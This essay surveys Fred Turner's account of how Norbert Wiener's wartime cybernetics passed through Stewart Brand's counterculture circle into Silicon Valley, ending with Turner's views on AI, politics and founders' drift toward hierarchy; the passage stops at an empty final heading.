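# Fred Turner on cybernetics, Norbert Wiener and the origins of today's AI visions

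## Feedback, information and the wartime laboratory

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), coined the name in 1947 and used it as the title of a book the next year. The field grew partly out of wartime research on anti-aircraft guns. Biologists, psychologists and anthropologists soon took it up. The movement faded fairly quickly in the United States, but its vocabulary of feedback, information and systems spread well beyond the field.

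Fred Turner, a media historian at Stanford University and former journalist, has traced how that vocabulary reached Silicon Valley. His book *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) follows the writers and entrepreneurs around Stewart Brand, founder of the Whole Earth Catalog, from the late 1960s to the late 1990s. Turner begins by asking why views of computers changed so much. In the winter of 1964, students marching for free speech at Berkeley punched the word "STRIKE" into blank computer cards and hung them around their necks. One wore a sign asking the university not to "fold, bend, spindle or mutilate" him. Computers stood for bureaucracy and, soon, for the Vietnam War. Thirty years later, Nicholas Negroponte of MIT was predicting that the Internet would flatten organisations and decentralise control, and dozens of others agreed.

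Turner doesn't think changes in the hardware are enough to explain why people reversed their view of computers and came to see them as liberating. He grants that computers had shrunk from rooms to desks and that people could send messages through them, but a computer on an office desk can also tie an employee more tightly to the corporation. In *From the Electronic Frontier to the Anthropocene* (Turner and Jandrić, 2015), he recalls picking up his first copy of the magazine Wired in 1996 and finding Brand, a hero of the counterculture, promoting computers. His search for an explanation led him back to the military research of the 1940s, where he found ideas and a way of working that the counterculture would later adopt.

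### The anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, and offered his services. He took up the problem of hitting an aeroplane from the ground. Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, says in an interview with Sina Najafi, *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003), that a shell could take as long as 20 seconds to reach its target. A bomber flying at 100 metres per second covers two kilometres in that time, so a gunner has to aim ahead of the plane, at the point where the shell will meet it.

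The simplest guess is that the plane will carry on in a straight line. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, saw much merit in this guess, because a pilot who weaves spends longer on his mission and in danger. Once the first shell bursts, though, he probably will weave. If he could do so as freely as a good poker player varies his game, the gunner would have little chance. But too sharp a turn will knock the pilot unconscious or tear the plane apart. When he moves the controls, the new airflow takes time to develop, and the resulting acceleration has to change the plane's speed before it changes its position. A man under fire also tends to fall back on his training. So the plane's recent path gives some clue to where it will be in the next few seconds, even when the path curves.

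Wiener's method was to take the plane's past positions, multiply each by a weight and add up the results. Straight-line extrapolation is a simple case of this. To predict one second ahead from readings one second apart, double the latest position and subtract the one before it. Wiener's contribution was a way to find the best weights. Write f(t) for the position at time t, and a(τ) for the weight on the position τ seconds ago. The prediction is then

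∫₀^∞ a(τ) f(t − τ) dτ

and, for a lead of h seconds, the best weights are those that minimise the average squared difference between this number and f(t + h), the position the plane actually reaches. The integral starts at zero because the machine has only the past to work with.

No single predictor is best for every path, and the right choice depends on the statistics of the flying. Wiener and his partner on the project, Julian Bigelow, found that the better a design handled smooth curves, the more violently it swung in response to small bumps. Galison adds that the machine compiled new statistics for each run, and that data from one pilot did not predict another pilot's flying very well.

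The predictor failed as a weapon. Galison says Wiener never got it to work more than a couple of seconds ahead, when the gunner needed up to 20. Wiener conceded that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special equipment for predicting curved flight. According to KubeDojo's *The Cybernetics Movement*, an unsigned online history, even a couple of seconds impressed visitors, including George Stibitz, who called the machine "uncanny" in July 1942. The mathematics was more useful. The government used it to smooth data, and engineers used it to design filters that separate a signal from noise.

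### A model of the enemy

Wiener moved from this device to a general science by considering the gunner and the pilot. In most gun systems of the time a person still aimed the gun, so the designer's mathematics had to account for the gunner's reactions, including the lags between his decision and his hand and between his hand and the gun. The pilot posed the same problem. An observer on the ground could not tell whether a plane rocked because of its pilot, its design or a gust of wind, and for prediction it made no difference. Wartime engineers called something treated this way, by its inputs and outputs, a "black box". Wiener could treat both the pilot and the gunner as servomechanisms, devices that keep correcting their own motion towards a goal.

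Wiener and Bigelow looked for evidence that the comparison held. A steering engine that corrects too strongly will overshoot, correct back, overshoot further and finally swing out of control. If people steer their hands in a similar way, there ought to be an illness in which the hand does this. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, who answered at once that there was one, called purpose tremor. It often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, and a patient who has it cannot pick up a glass of water without spilling it. This is good evidence about voluntary movement but much weaker evidence about purpose in general, which the three men took up next.

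"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a 1943 paper by Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow, counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that this definition ruled nothing out. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve would seem to qualify. Wiener and Rosenblueth replied that they would call even a crooked roulette wheel purposeful, though only passively, whereas a guided missile is actively so. This distinction does not answer most of Taylor's objection.

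Galison argues that this science began with a picture of an enemy. He compares it with two others from the war, the racist image of the Japanese as subhuman and the anonymous inhabitants of a city seen from a bomber. Wiener's enemy was a cold calculator, half man and half machine, and the Allied gunner knew him only through the movements of his plane. The same description fitted the gunner, so it was extended to the Allied side too. In Galison's words, "The enemy as human-machine black box becomes us". Galison says that by 1950 Wiener had dropped the military context and was treating all human intention as self-correction.

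The order of events in Wiener's book supports this, but Wiener also names predecessors whose work had nothing to do with bombers. James Clerk Maxwell had analysed the governor of the steam engine in 1868. The physiologist Walter Cannon, a colleague of Rosenblueth, had described how the body keeps itself in balance. Galison doesn't claim that the war made the outcome inevitable. In his earlier essay, he warns against seeing cybernetics as "a logically impelled set of beliefs". He also points out that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson used the same concepts to understand societies. The wartime enemy therefore helps explain why Wiener generalised as he did, but it explains much less about what others would do with his ideas.

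### Feedback

Feedback means using the measured result of an action to correct the next action. In the collection of his sayings at organism.earth, Wiener describes it as control based on a machine's "actual performance rather than its expected performance". One of his examples is a railway signalman. If he pulls a lever and assumes that the signal has moved, he may be wrong, because snow can jam the signal arm. A telltale in his tower provides feedback by showing the arm's real position. A thermostat uses feedback without a human operator, comparing the temperature of the house with a setting and turning the heating up or down.

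A small calculation, not Wiener's, shows how such a loop behaves. Let e be the error, the gap between the target and the present state. At each step the device measures e and corrects by k times e, leaving an error of (1 − k)e. Suppose a room starts 4 degrees too cold.

| Step | Error when k = 0.5 | Error when k = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | −4.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.76 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −6.91 |
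| 4 | 0.25 | 8.29 |

With k = 0.5, each step halves the error and the room settles. With k = 2.2, the room swings between too cold and too hot, and each swing is a fifth larger than the last. In this simple model, the error shrinks only if k is between 0 and 2. The device in the right-hand column measures perfectly and always pushes in the correct direction, but it fails because it pushes too hard. Feedback therefore doesn't guarantee stability, and Wiener spent much of his chapter on the subject working out when a loop will start to oscillate.

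The target doesn't appear in the calculation, which is the same whether someone has set the thermostat to 20 degrees or 35. A loop that works perfectly will hold a house at a temperature that makes its occupants ill if that is the setting. Somebody outside the loop has to choose the setting, and people can easily forget this when they describe a society or an economy as a feedback system.

### Information and self-regulation

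Wiener's definition of information also came from engineering. His unit was a single decision between two equally probable alternatives, which engineers now call a bit. Picking out one of eight equally likely messages takes three such decisions. A telegraph that could send only one message would convey no information. Wiener then connected this quantity with entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. He took information to measure how organised a system is, which made it the negative of entropy.

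Wiener used "information" much more loosely when he wrote for general readers. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which he revised in 1954, Wiener (1950) calls information the content of what we exchange with the outer world as we adjust to it. The word had meant a quantity that an engineer could calculate, and now it covered nearly all contact between a creature and its surroundings. Wiener also argued that giving an order to a machine is not essentially different from giving one to a person, since in both cases a message goes out and a sign of compliance comes back. He thought society could be understood only through its messages.

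The same book describes life in these terms. The universe as a whole tends towards disorder, but living things inhabit local pockets where organisation increases for a time. A person, Wiener wrote, is like a whirlpool in a river, which keeps its shape while the water changes. We are "not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves". The next sentence is "A pattern is a message", which Popova (2019) places at the head of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, an essay on the book. Here Wiener moves from physics to the idea that a human being is fundamentally information. The metaphor is suggestive, but the arithmetic of choices does not show that a person is only a pattern.

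When feedback works, a system regulates itself, holding a state without outside commands at every step. The standard biological example is homeostasis, the body's maintenance of its internal conditions. We suspect illness when body temperature shifts by half a degree centigrade, and a permanent shift of five degrees is scarcely compatible with life. Wiener compared the body's equipment for this regulation to the thermostats and governors of a large chemical plant.

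Wiener was far less hopeful about societies. He thought the evidence was against the belief, held by many Americans, that free competition regulates itself and serves the common good. Drawing on the new theory of games, he described the market as a contest in which players form coalitions and betray them, and concluded that "there is no homeostasis whatever." In his view, small, close communities do regulate themselves to a considerable degree, because neighbours have to go on living together. In large ones, the powerful can shield themselves from public opinion, above all by controlling the means of communication. This view is hard to reconcile with the lesson that others drew from cybernetics after the war. *Annotation of "The Shifting Politics of the Computational Metaphor" by Fred Turner*, a student's summary of Turner's first chapter by Silviolorusso, describes a vision of society as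 a network that balances itself through the flow of information and needs no hierarchy. Readers could take the concepts for that vision from Wiener, but only by setting aside his account of the market.

### The laboratory as a way of working

Turner also argues that the military research of the 1940s and 1950s produced a "free-wheeling, interdisciplinary, and highly entrepreneurial" style of work, in which scientists, soldiers, technicians and administrators collaborated across bureaucratic lines. In the usual account, this research was a grey world of rank and routine against which the 1960s rebelled. His first chapter uses the example of the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, or Rad Lab, which developed radar. In Silviolorusso's summary, such laboratories were highly bureaucratic but left room for initiative and for collaboration between specialists who had never worked together before.

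Cybernetics gave researchers from different fields a common language. If a gun, a nerve and an office are all systems that process information, an engineer has a reason to talk about nerves. Turner says in his conversation with Jandrić that language was only part of the explanation. American researchers were also terribly afraid of losing the war, and later of falling behind the Soviet Union, so they tried many approaches at once.

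Wiener's memoir of the period supports the general picture but traces the idea of such collaboration to before the war. He wanted teams of specialists who knew their neighbours' fields and worked "not as subordinates of some great executive officer". He and Rosenblueth had agreed on this during years of monthly dinners at Harvard Medical School, where speakers faced unsparing criticism from people in other disciplines. The war added money, urgency and many more people. Galison puts the cost of the radar programme at $2 billion and says that thousands of engineers and scientists came out of the war with experience of feedback devices. The researchers' freedom also had limits, since the military purpose was fixed and officials classified Wiener's own report on prediction as secret.

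Wiener's predictor was not a Rad Lab project, although Silviolorusso's summary places it there. Wiener worked at MIT but answered to Warren Weaver, who ran the fire-control section of the National Defense Research Committee. Weaver's section issued Wiener's report. The committee, a government body, also oversaw the Rad Lab, but through a separate section for microwave radar. KubeDojo gives the predictor's first-year budget as $2,325. The two projects shared a campus, a government sponsor and an interest in hitting aircraft, but they had separate funds and supervisors, and the Rad Lab was far larger. The Rad Lab is evidence for Turner's claim about working culture, but cybernetics was not its product.

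The ideas and the working style are easier to see together in a meeting that Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann called at Princeton in the winter of 1943–44. Physiologists explained their problems to designers of computing machines, who explained their methods in return. By the end, Wiener recalled, people in each group could already use ideas the others had developed, and they agreed that they should try to build a common vocabulary.

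## How cybernetics reached Silicon Valley through the counterculture

A few years before the Princeton meeting, another group of American scholars began asking how a country could raise citizens who would not follow a dictator. Turner sees their answer as a second source of the ideas that Brand's generation took up. He tells the story in *The Democratic Surround* (2013) and summarised it in an interview with the media scholar Henry Jenkins, also titled *The Democratic Surround* (2014).

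### The democratic surround

In the late 1930s many Americans blamed mass media for Hitler's rise. They feared broadcasting itself as well as what he broadcast, because millions of people listening to one voice seemed to be practising for life under one leader. Fascism also drew crowds in the United States. Some 20,000 people attended a pro-fascist rally at Madison Square Garden in New York in February 1939, as Turner recounts in an excerpt from *Democratic Surround*. A government that responded with its own mass propaganda might produce the obedient crowds it was trying to prevent.

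From about 1941, some 60 social scientists who called themselves the Committee for National Morale looked for a way around this problem. Among them were the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, who were then married. They thought that democratic citizens should reason, choose and get on with people unlike themselves, and that people could acquire these habits through practice. They proposed exhibitions that would surround visitors with images and sounds. Visitors would walk around freely and work out the meaning for themselves, alongside others doing the same. The Committee didn't know how to build such exhibitions, but artists who had worked at the Bauhaus design school and then fled Germany did. Two of them, Herbert Bayer and László Moholy-Nagy, designed wartime exhibitions along these lines.

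Nobody gives orders inside a surround, but somebody chooses its pictures, much as somebody sets a thermostat. Turner told Jenkins that surrounds gave rise to a new mode of management he calls "self-regulation through media". The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Jesse Walker on the Hidden History of Multimedia*, called it "a subtler sort of manipulation".

This idea did not come from Wiener. The Committee was at work two years before he, Rosenblueth and Bigelow published their paper about purpose, and seven years before *Cybernetics*. Bateson links the two histories. He later worked with Wiener, and in 1951 he and the psychiatrist Jürgen Ruesch described the self as largely shaped by a web of information exchange.

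### Stewart Brand learns to think in systems

As a Stanford freshman in 1957, Brand wrote in his diary that a Soviet invasion would make him a gear in a machine. He wrote that he would fight, not for America or even for democracy, but "for individualism and personal liberty". In *Stewart Brand Meets the Cybernetic Counterculture* (2006), a chapter of *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, Turner describes how Brand found a theory for this fear in a biology class taught by Paul Ehrlich, who later became famous for predicting disaster from population growth. Ehrlich described individuals, populations and landscapes as systems in constant exchange with one another, and he played down ranked categories such as species and subspecies. In this view, evolution maintains order without anyone in command. Turner says that Brand could now see the Soviet Union, and bureaucracies in general, as monocultures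 that suppress the variation evolution needs. In 1958 Brand wrote that "the responsibility of evolution is on each individual man".

The idea of self-regulation had already changed here, because Wiener's devices correct themselves towards a goal and natural selection has none. Brand also derived a duty to be free from biology, but biological facts cannot justify such a duty.

Brand discovered Wiener's work through artists. After graduating he served two years in the army, and from 1961 he spent weekends in lower Manhattan. There the composer John Cage was arguing that an artist should have no purpose, and Allan Kaprow was staging "happenings" in which the audience wandered among performers and junk. Between 1963 and 1966 Brand worked on and off for USCO, an art troupe that lived in an old church in Garnerville, New York, and put on shows with strobe lights, tape decks and slide projectors.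 One founder, the poet Gerd Stern, knew Wiener's writings thoroughly. Turner argues that light and mystical "energy" played the part in USCO's work that information played for Wiener, as a universal force running through people, groups and machines. Unlike Wiener's information, this energy could not be measured.

Brand took his role from the "Comprehensive Designer", which Buckminster Fuller, the architect who patented the geodesic dome, described in 1963. This designer would stand outside industry and government, study the data they produced, see the whole pattern that specialists missed, and turn their products into tools for human happiness. Party politics would become irrelevant because the designer would supply what people needed. This is hard to combine with Ehrlich's biology, because it is not clear why a system that needs no commander would need one man who can see all of it. Turner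 observes that politics gave way to a creative elite. He adds that Fuller presented his roving, collaborative life as new, though it had a precedent in the wartime Rad Lab.

Brand tried out the role in January 1966, when he helped organise the Trips Festival, three nights of music and LSD in a San Francisco union hall. The organisers provided bands, projectors, closed-circuit television and microphones that anyone could use. In Turner's account, Brand set the conditions for the event but did not direct it.

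### Two countercultures

Turner thinks historians have wrongly treated the counterculture as one movement. The New Left grew out of the civil rights struggle and the Free Speech Movement at Berkeley. Its members wrote statements, chose leaders and marched to change policy. The people he calls the New Communalists wanted to change consciousness and expected society to follow. In October 1965 the novelist Ken Kesey, who led a travelling LSD troupe called the Merry Pranksters, spoke at a Berkeley rally against the Vietnam War. He told the crowd that marching wouldn't stop the war, because "That's what they do", and then played "Home on the Range" on his harmonica, but the crowd still marched.

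The division was partly personal. In *from counterculture to cyberculture (ft. fred turner)*, Turner told the podcast host Jasmine Sun that he once mentioned Brand to Todd Gitlin, a leader of Students for a Democratic Society, and later Gitlin to Brand. Each man replied, "Ugh, that guy." But many people must have belonged a little to both camps. In his 2005 article *Where the Counterculture Met the New Economy*, Turner called the movements distinct "if sometimes overlapping".

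People who rejected both government and the struggle to take it over still had to explain how a community would hold together. Cybernetics offered an explanation when they read it as a picture of a society that balances itself without hierarchy. Peter Rabbit, a founder of the Drop City commune in Colorado, wrote that the commune had no political structure and that "the cosmic forces mesh with people". Cybernetics also comforted a generation raised under the threat of nuclear war. Turner writes that many thought they saw the possibility of harmony in the idea of the globe as a single pattern of information.

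Not everyone got this outlook from books. Brand recalled that when he first met Kesey and the Pranksters, they didn't know Fuller's writings or cybernetic theory. Turner sees a deep sympathy with both in their performances, but his evidence in their case shows a resemblance without establishing influence.

### The Whole Earth Catalog as a network forum

In the spring of 1968 Brand noticed that his friends were leaving the city to found communes. He had just inherited $100,000 in stock, and the mail-order catalogue of the outdoor outfitter L.L.Bean gave him the idea of making one for them. The first Whole Earth Catalog ran to 61 pages and listed 133 items, including a one-man sawmill and a Hewlett-Packard calculator priced at $4,900. Each entry had a short review, a price and directions for getting the item, since Brand didn't sell the goods. The Catalog also recommended Wiener's *Cybernetics*.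 John Brockman, who introduces Turner's chapter, remembers a day in 1968 when he and Brand sat underlining a copy of Wiener's book while Brand's wife Lois worked on the layout. Within four years the Catalog had grown to more than 400 pages and sold over 1.5 million copies.

Turner counted the items in the Whole Earth Catalog and found that about 80% were books. He concludes that Brand was mostly offering ways to rethink one's place in the world, and that the Catalog's readers had turned towards an immaterial, information-based community before they had computers. The Catalog's inclusion of a calculator and a book by Wiener supports him. The count itself is weaker evidence because the books could also have taught practical skills, and two of the Catalog's seven sections covered shelter and land use, and industry and craft.

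Turner's other argument is about the Catalog's readers, who wrote many of its reviews and whose letters to one another Brand printed from 1969. Turner calls such a place a "network forum", a concept he builds from two others. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described "boundary objects", such as maps, that specialists in different fields can all use without giving up their own field. Galison described laboratories as "trading zones", where different kinds of physicist develop a simplified language for working together. The Catalog combined the two. A commune dweller and an engineer could each use it for private ends, but by contributing to the same pages they picked up each other's terms and began to see themselves as one network. The commune dweller could see his project as akin to advanced technology, and the engineer could see his circuits as tools for changing minds. The person who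 convenes such a forum also benefits, because he learns the shared language first and can speak for the group.

A forum also has limits, which its members may not notice. McCarthy's (2008) review of the book, *Fred Turner, From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, notes Turner's finding that the Catalog almost completely ignored the Vietnam War. Turner told Sun that he was pained to find it recommending used military gear in 1969, while American soldiers were dying in large numbers.

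### The communes as a test

People in the communes tried to live by self-regulation. Americans had founded some 600 communes in the two centuries before 1965. In the next seven years, by the estimates Turner cites, they founded between 2,000 and 6,000. His figures for how many people took part are less consistent. In his book, he writes that tens of thousands set out between 1967 and 1970, but in interviews he gives a figure of 750,000 to a million for 1966 to 1973. The higher figures imply an average of 125 to 500 people per commune, which seems too many unless members came and went quickly. The Farm in Tennessee, one of the best-known communes, had about 1,500 members at its peak, including those in its outposts.

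Turner told Jandrić that most of the communes collapsed within a year. In *Don't Be Evil* (2017), an interview with Logic magazine, he said that virtually all had gone by 1973, and he wrote in a 2005 article that most disappeared in the mid-1970s. The few that lasted tended to have highly structured governance and often a religion. This fits the idea that communities need rules, but the collapse alone doesn't prove it, because the historians Turner cites also blame the recession of 1973 and the withdrawal of American troops from Vietnam.

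The former commune members Turner interviewed mostly described groups run by charismatic men, in which women cooked and looked after children. He had expected free love and equality. He called many communes among the most racially segregated and authoritarian spaces he had ever looked at. Turner argues that a group without formal rules still has to divide up work, food and influence, and that if it cannot do so openly, its members fall back on charisma and the habits they grew up with. One former member told him that it was "just easier to work with people like yourself", a remark Turner repeated to Ethan Zuckerman in *The Real Silicon Valley*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet.

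The Pranksters show how a group can hide power in this way. Kesey paid most of the bills, but he called himself the "non-navigator". Members spun a pointer to choose who would rule for half an hour, and for large decisions they tossed coins to consult the I Ching, the Chinese book of divination. These devices shared out some power, but Turner argues that they also drew attention away from Kesey, who held most of it.

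Turner's evidence comes from the communes he studied and the people he managed to interview, not from a representative sample. It also doesn't show that groups can never govern themselves informally. Wiener thought that small communities could, because neighbours have to go on living together. Many of the communards, who were young, mostly white and middle-class, didn't have to stay together, because they knew they could go back to college or a job.

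### From Bateson to Wired

As the communes were failing, Brand took up a different version of cybernetics, that of Bateson, whose essays appeared in 1972 as *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*. In one of Bateson's examples, a man fells a tree with an axe, aiming each stroke according to the cut left by the last. Explaining what he does requires following a circuit from the tree to his eyes, brain, muscles and axe and back to the tree. If any link breaks, the correction stops. Bateson therefore located mind in the whole circuit rather than in the man's head. The circuit carries information, which he defined as a difference that makes a difference.

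He therefore argued that no part of such a system can control the whole, since what each part does depends on what comes back to it from the rest. People who pursue a single purpose see only part of the circuit and may wreck the rest. One can accept the analysis of tree-felling without agreeing that the axe is part of a mind, because something can cause thinking without itself thinking. The warning about control doesn't depend on the claim about the axe, and it counts against Fuller's idea of a designer who stands outside the system and sees all of it.

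Brand profiled Bateson for Harper's magazine and in 1974 reprinted the piece as half of a small book, *Two Cybernetic Frontiers*. The other half was an admiring report on young computer programmers, and an epilogue contained an early printed use of the term "personal computer". The book combined the ideas of Bateson, who distrusted the wish for control, with an account of people gaining control of powerful machines. Brand also published Bateson in CoEvolution Quarterly, the magazine that succeeded the Catalog's supplements.

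The next network forum ran on a computer. In 1985 Larry Brilliant, a former commune member who sold conferencing software, offered Brand a system for discussing items from the Catalog. Brand let the users choose their own topics instead. He called it the Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link, or the WELL, and charged $8 to subscribe and $2 an hour, when other systems charged about $25 an hour. Three veterans of The Farm managed it in its early years. By then their old commune had stopped pooling its resources because of debt and discontent with its founder's authority. On the WELL, they used software in place of some rules, such as a "Bozo filter" that let members hide messages from someone whose posts they disliked. The managers removed only three people in six years, and let all three back in.

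This worked better than the communes, but the WELL's members didn't have to divide land, food or housework. Bay Area computer workers in the early 1980s changed jobs every two or three years, and the WELL was a good place to find the next one. The freelance researcher Reva Basch got work at the San Francisco Chronicle after a columnist noticed her posts. In 1992, about 70 people, or 1% of the members, wrote half of the contributions. The WELL had only a few thousand users but became famous, partly because Brand gave journalists free accounts. One member, the writer Howard Rheingold, used it as his model of a "virtual community" in a 1993 book.

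Kevin Kelly, who had edited CoEvolution Quarterly, became executive editor of Wired when it started in 1993. He argued that the world was a series of interlocking information systems that were eroding the bureaucracies of the industrial age. Wired's editors brought former hippies together with telecommunications executives and free-market politicians, and put the Republican congressman Newt Gingrich on one cover. Gingrich condemned the drugs and free love of the 1960s, but he shared the Whole Earth group's liking for entrepreneurs, elites equipped with new technology, and smaller government. The deregulated market was now treated as the self-regulating system, although Wiener had found no self-regulation in it.

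### Did business take over the movement?

In Turner's view, the New Communalists wanted to build a society around consumption from the beginning, so business did not have to corrupt them. When Sun raised the idea that the meeting of hippies and Republicans was co-optation, in which business takes over a rebellion and sells it back to the public, Turner rejected it. He calls this account the "Bambi Syndrome", after the film in which all is well until the mother dies. Brand had modelled his first large project on a shop's catalogue and thought business was the best way to bring about social change. The Trips Festival took in $12,500 in three days, and within two weeks the promoter Bill Graham was staging one every weekend.

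This is convincing for Brand's own circle, but less so for the people who went to live on the land. In his 2005 article, Turner refers to the "anticommercial bent" of their movement and asks why its members would have wanted a catalogue at all. He grants in his book that there is "some truth" in the story of co-optation, and he told Logic that Apple had co-opted countercultural emblems. His evidence shows that commerce was present from the start, but not that everyone welcomed it.

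Turner does think something was lost, but earlier. Mead's generation had wanted the state, the universities and business to build a society that welcomed racial, sexual and political difference. The New Communalists, he told Jenkins, kept the hope of personal fulfilment but dropped the state and the concern with difference. The older group had failings here too, as a reviewer of *The Democratic Surround* for the Society for U.S. Intellectual History (S-USIH) points out: nearly all the people in the book who preached inclusion were white men.

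### How much did one network matter?

Reviewers have disagreed about how much of this history one group can explain. Brian Doherty, reviewing the book for Reason in *Cold War Meets Counterculture*, thought Turner "makes a strong case" for putting Brand at the centre of the change in how people saw computers. Marjory Blumenthal (2007), in *How the Internet Got Its Groove*, thought Turner gave Brand and the West Coast too much importance and almost completely neglected Al Gore and the Clinton administration. The administration's task force on information infrastructure and the advisers around it had set off discussions across the country that she judged as influential as Wired. She also found it unclear how many people had read the thinkers Turner quotes, or how anyone could measure their influence.

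Turner later told Zuckerman that people took him to be saying that the counterculture produced the Internet, when he had meant only that hippies made respectable a turn towards computers that was already under way. This answers the charge that he leaves out the engineers, but not the point about Gore, since a vice-president can also make a technology respectable.

Turner cites sales figures, which show that the Catalog travelled far beyond the communes, and some vivid testimony from readers. Gareth Branwyn, who first saw it in a small Virginia town in 1971, called it "my doorway to Bucky Fuller, Gregory Bateson, whole systems, communes". This evidence can't establish how many other readers picked up cybernetic ideas from it and how many wanted only the tent or the sawmill.

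## What Turner concludes about AI

Turner has not written a book about AI. His books cover the memory of the Vietnam War, wartime exhibitions, Brand's circle and the working people of Silicon Valley, and his next is about New York artists between 1975 and 1993. His views on AI come from interviews and a few essays. The fullest source is his 2025 conversation with Sun. He added to it in CAPTivated's *The Personalized Public Sphere with Fred Turner*, a podcast recorded after his 2025 essay on Silicon Valley's move to Texas. In both he is partly thinking aloud, so his wording is looser than in his books.

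### Is a person only information?

People who expect AI to match human intelligence often tell Sun that the body is just a system of information. They argue that a machine with the same information would be as intelligent as the person. A cook may know things she can't put into words, but cameras and sensors could record what she does. Turner recognised this as an idea from Wiener's cybernetics, and he thinks people can believe it only by ignoring how bodies work.

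"I cannot download my consciousness fast enough to stop arthritis," said Turner, who was 64. He thinks the idea of downloading consciousness is more plausible to some people than to others. Nobody looks twice at him in a Shanghai airport, so he can imagine himself as a bit moving through an information system, but people whom guards stop because of their colour or clothes can't forget their bodies so easily. He also thinks people tend to picture themselves as the machines of their time. The historian Anson Rabinbach showed that factory-age Americans imagined themselves as motors, and Turner traces our talk of food as "fuel" to that period.

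The examples of the airport and the motor help explain why the belief is attractive, but they don't show that it is false. People who compared themselves to motors were partly right, since a body does turn food into work. Many philosophers defend a computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is information processing and could happen in any material that supports the right processes. Addition works this way, since an abacus and a chip can both really add, but a perfect simulation of a stomach digests nothing. The dispute is over whether pain and understanding are more like addition or digestion, and the example of arthritis doesn't settle it.

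Someone who builds AI can also avoid the question. Wiener's predictor didn't need to feel a pilot's fear to estimate where his plane would be. A machine may do a person's work without being a person, and most forecasts about AI's effects depend only on whether it can do the work. Turner's objection applies to the further claim that a person is only information that a machine could copy.

His argument is more convincing when he turns to politics. Sun said that on the dating app Hinge she began sorting men by height and school, which she would hardly have noticed in person. Turner said he can talk politics over a beer with conservative friends in rural Maine, but that on Facebook they would be shouting at each other. These are anecdotes, but the point doesn't depend on any theory of mind, because even if a person were entirely information, three photographs and three short answers would leave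 out nearly all of it.

### Technology in place of politics

Turner defines politics as the redistribution of resources among groups that compete for them. Technical systems can move goods and messages efficiently, but people still have to decide who should get what. In *个人计算机与反文化篇(二)* ("The Personal Computer and the Counterculture, Part Two"), a 2023 interview by 黄, 崔 and 蔡, he said that "the answer is in politics, not in technology". He argued that better communication makes people more individual, but that freedom also requires institutions that share out resources and represent collective needs. He told CAPTivated that the cybernetic picture of society left out these institutions, along with the engineers who build and manage the network.

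Sun put the opposing case, popular in the technology industry, that politics need not be a struggle over a fixed stock of goods. If people build far more housing, for example, they don't have to fight over the same few houses. Turner said he was all in favour of abundance, but that "when there is pie, some people try to eat more than others". He said that even many of the poorest now live far better than people did in the Middle Ages, but those at the top still live entirely different lives.

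A small example, not Turner's, shows where each of them is right. Suppose a system divides 100 units of a resource between two towns, and each unit produces 3 points of benefit in the first town and 1 in the second. If its designers set it to maximise total benefit, it sends everything to the first town and produces 300 points. If they set it to make the towns equally well off, it sends 25 units to the first and 75 to the second, and each town gets 75 points. Doubling the supply doubles all these figures, but somebody still has to choose the rule. If neither town has any use for more than 75 points, though, both rules give the same division, so the choice between them no longer matters. Housing may be partly like this. Control of a company or a government isn't, because one person's share comes at another's expense however rich everyone becomes.

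Turner doesn't oppose technology in public life. He calls reading and writing "the essential technologies of democracy", and he wants institutions to choose the purposes for which people use AI. He told 黄 and colleagues that Facebook and some AI companies are essentially mining enterprises, which extract people's interactions and resell them. (Roughly) Daily's *I have said that Texas is a state of mind* quotes a similar argument from his Texas essay, that the industry spent the 1990s connecting people and now profits by selling patterns in the data they generate. Turner finds some hope in this, because governments have regulated extractive industries before. They broke up oil companies and made reluctant carmakers fit seat belts.

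Hanna Sistek, one of the hosts of CAPTivated, objected that companies and countries are racing to build general intelligence first. Turner replied that general intelligence is "a fantasy", and that its promoters leave it undefined because a vague goal can justify anything. He would develop AI for particular places where it has proved effective. He had just attended a conference in France where about 2,000 people, mostly civic leaders, discussed how new technologies could serve their institutions' missions. His approach is a sensible way for a hospital or a city to choose its software, but it doesn't answer Sistek, because countries can race to build better weapons or hacking tools without mentioning general intelligence. The seat belt was also a known remedy for a known danger, and regulators don't yet have an equally simple remedy for AI.

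### Why founders turned towards hierarchy

People in Silicon Valley used to talk about decentralisation, and Sun asked why so many of its leaders now seem drawn to hierarchy. Turner thinks part of the answer goes back to the counterculture. Brand's circle hoped that business and technology would do better than politics, and people with that hope may not object when a businessman takes over a job that belonged to voters.

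The other part is money. In the late 2000s, social media companies learned to earn enormous sums by watching what people did online and capturing their attention, a business that the scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism. Turner was spending time around Google News in 2006 and 2007, when the company's motto was "Don't be evil". He asked employees what was good, and they said providing information was. When he asked who provided it, they said Google did. By that reasoning, what was good for Google was good for the world, profits seemed to prove it, and regulators looked like an obstacle to something good.

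Founders also kept personal control as their companies grew. Mark Zuckerberg gave Facebook two classes of shares, which lets him decide any question himself. Turner calls this a dictatorship. He thinks leaders in this position can watch much of the world through systems that run smoothly and make money. In his view, elected government, which has to deal with people of every class and ability, looks wasteful to them by comparison, and they come to imagine running society the way they run their companies. Turner uses the word "techno-fascism" for this, though he knows many people find it too extreme.

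Turner rejects the defense that nobody has to use these companies' products. He says that a student can refuse to join a dating app, but that refusing puts the student at a disadvantage when everyone else is on it, and that buying something isn't the same as having a vote. This is a good answer about users, but it doesn't make a company a state, since an employee can resign more easily than a citizen can emigrate, and Zuckerberg has no police. Turner is also more convincing on how a founder could come to prefer hierarchy than on whether particular people do. His list of leaders who think this way includes Sundar Pichai, who runs Google but didn't found it, and Turner offers no evidence about Pichai's political views.

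### Accelerationism and the command chairs

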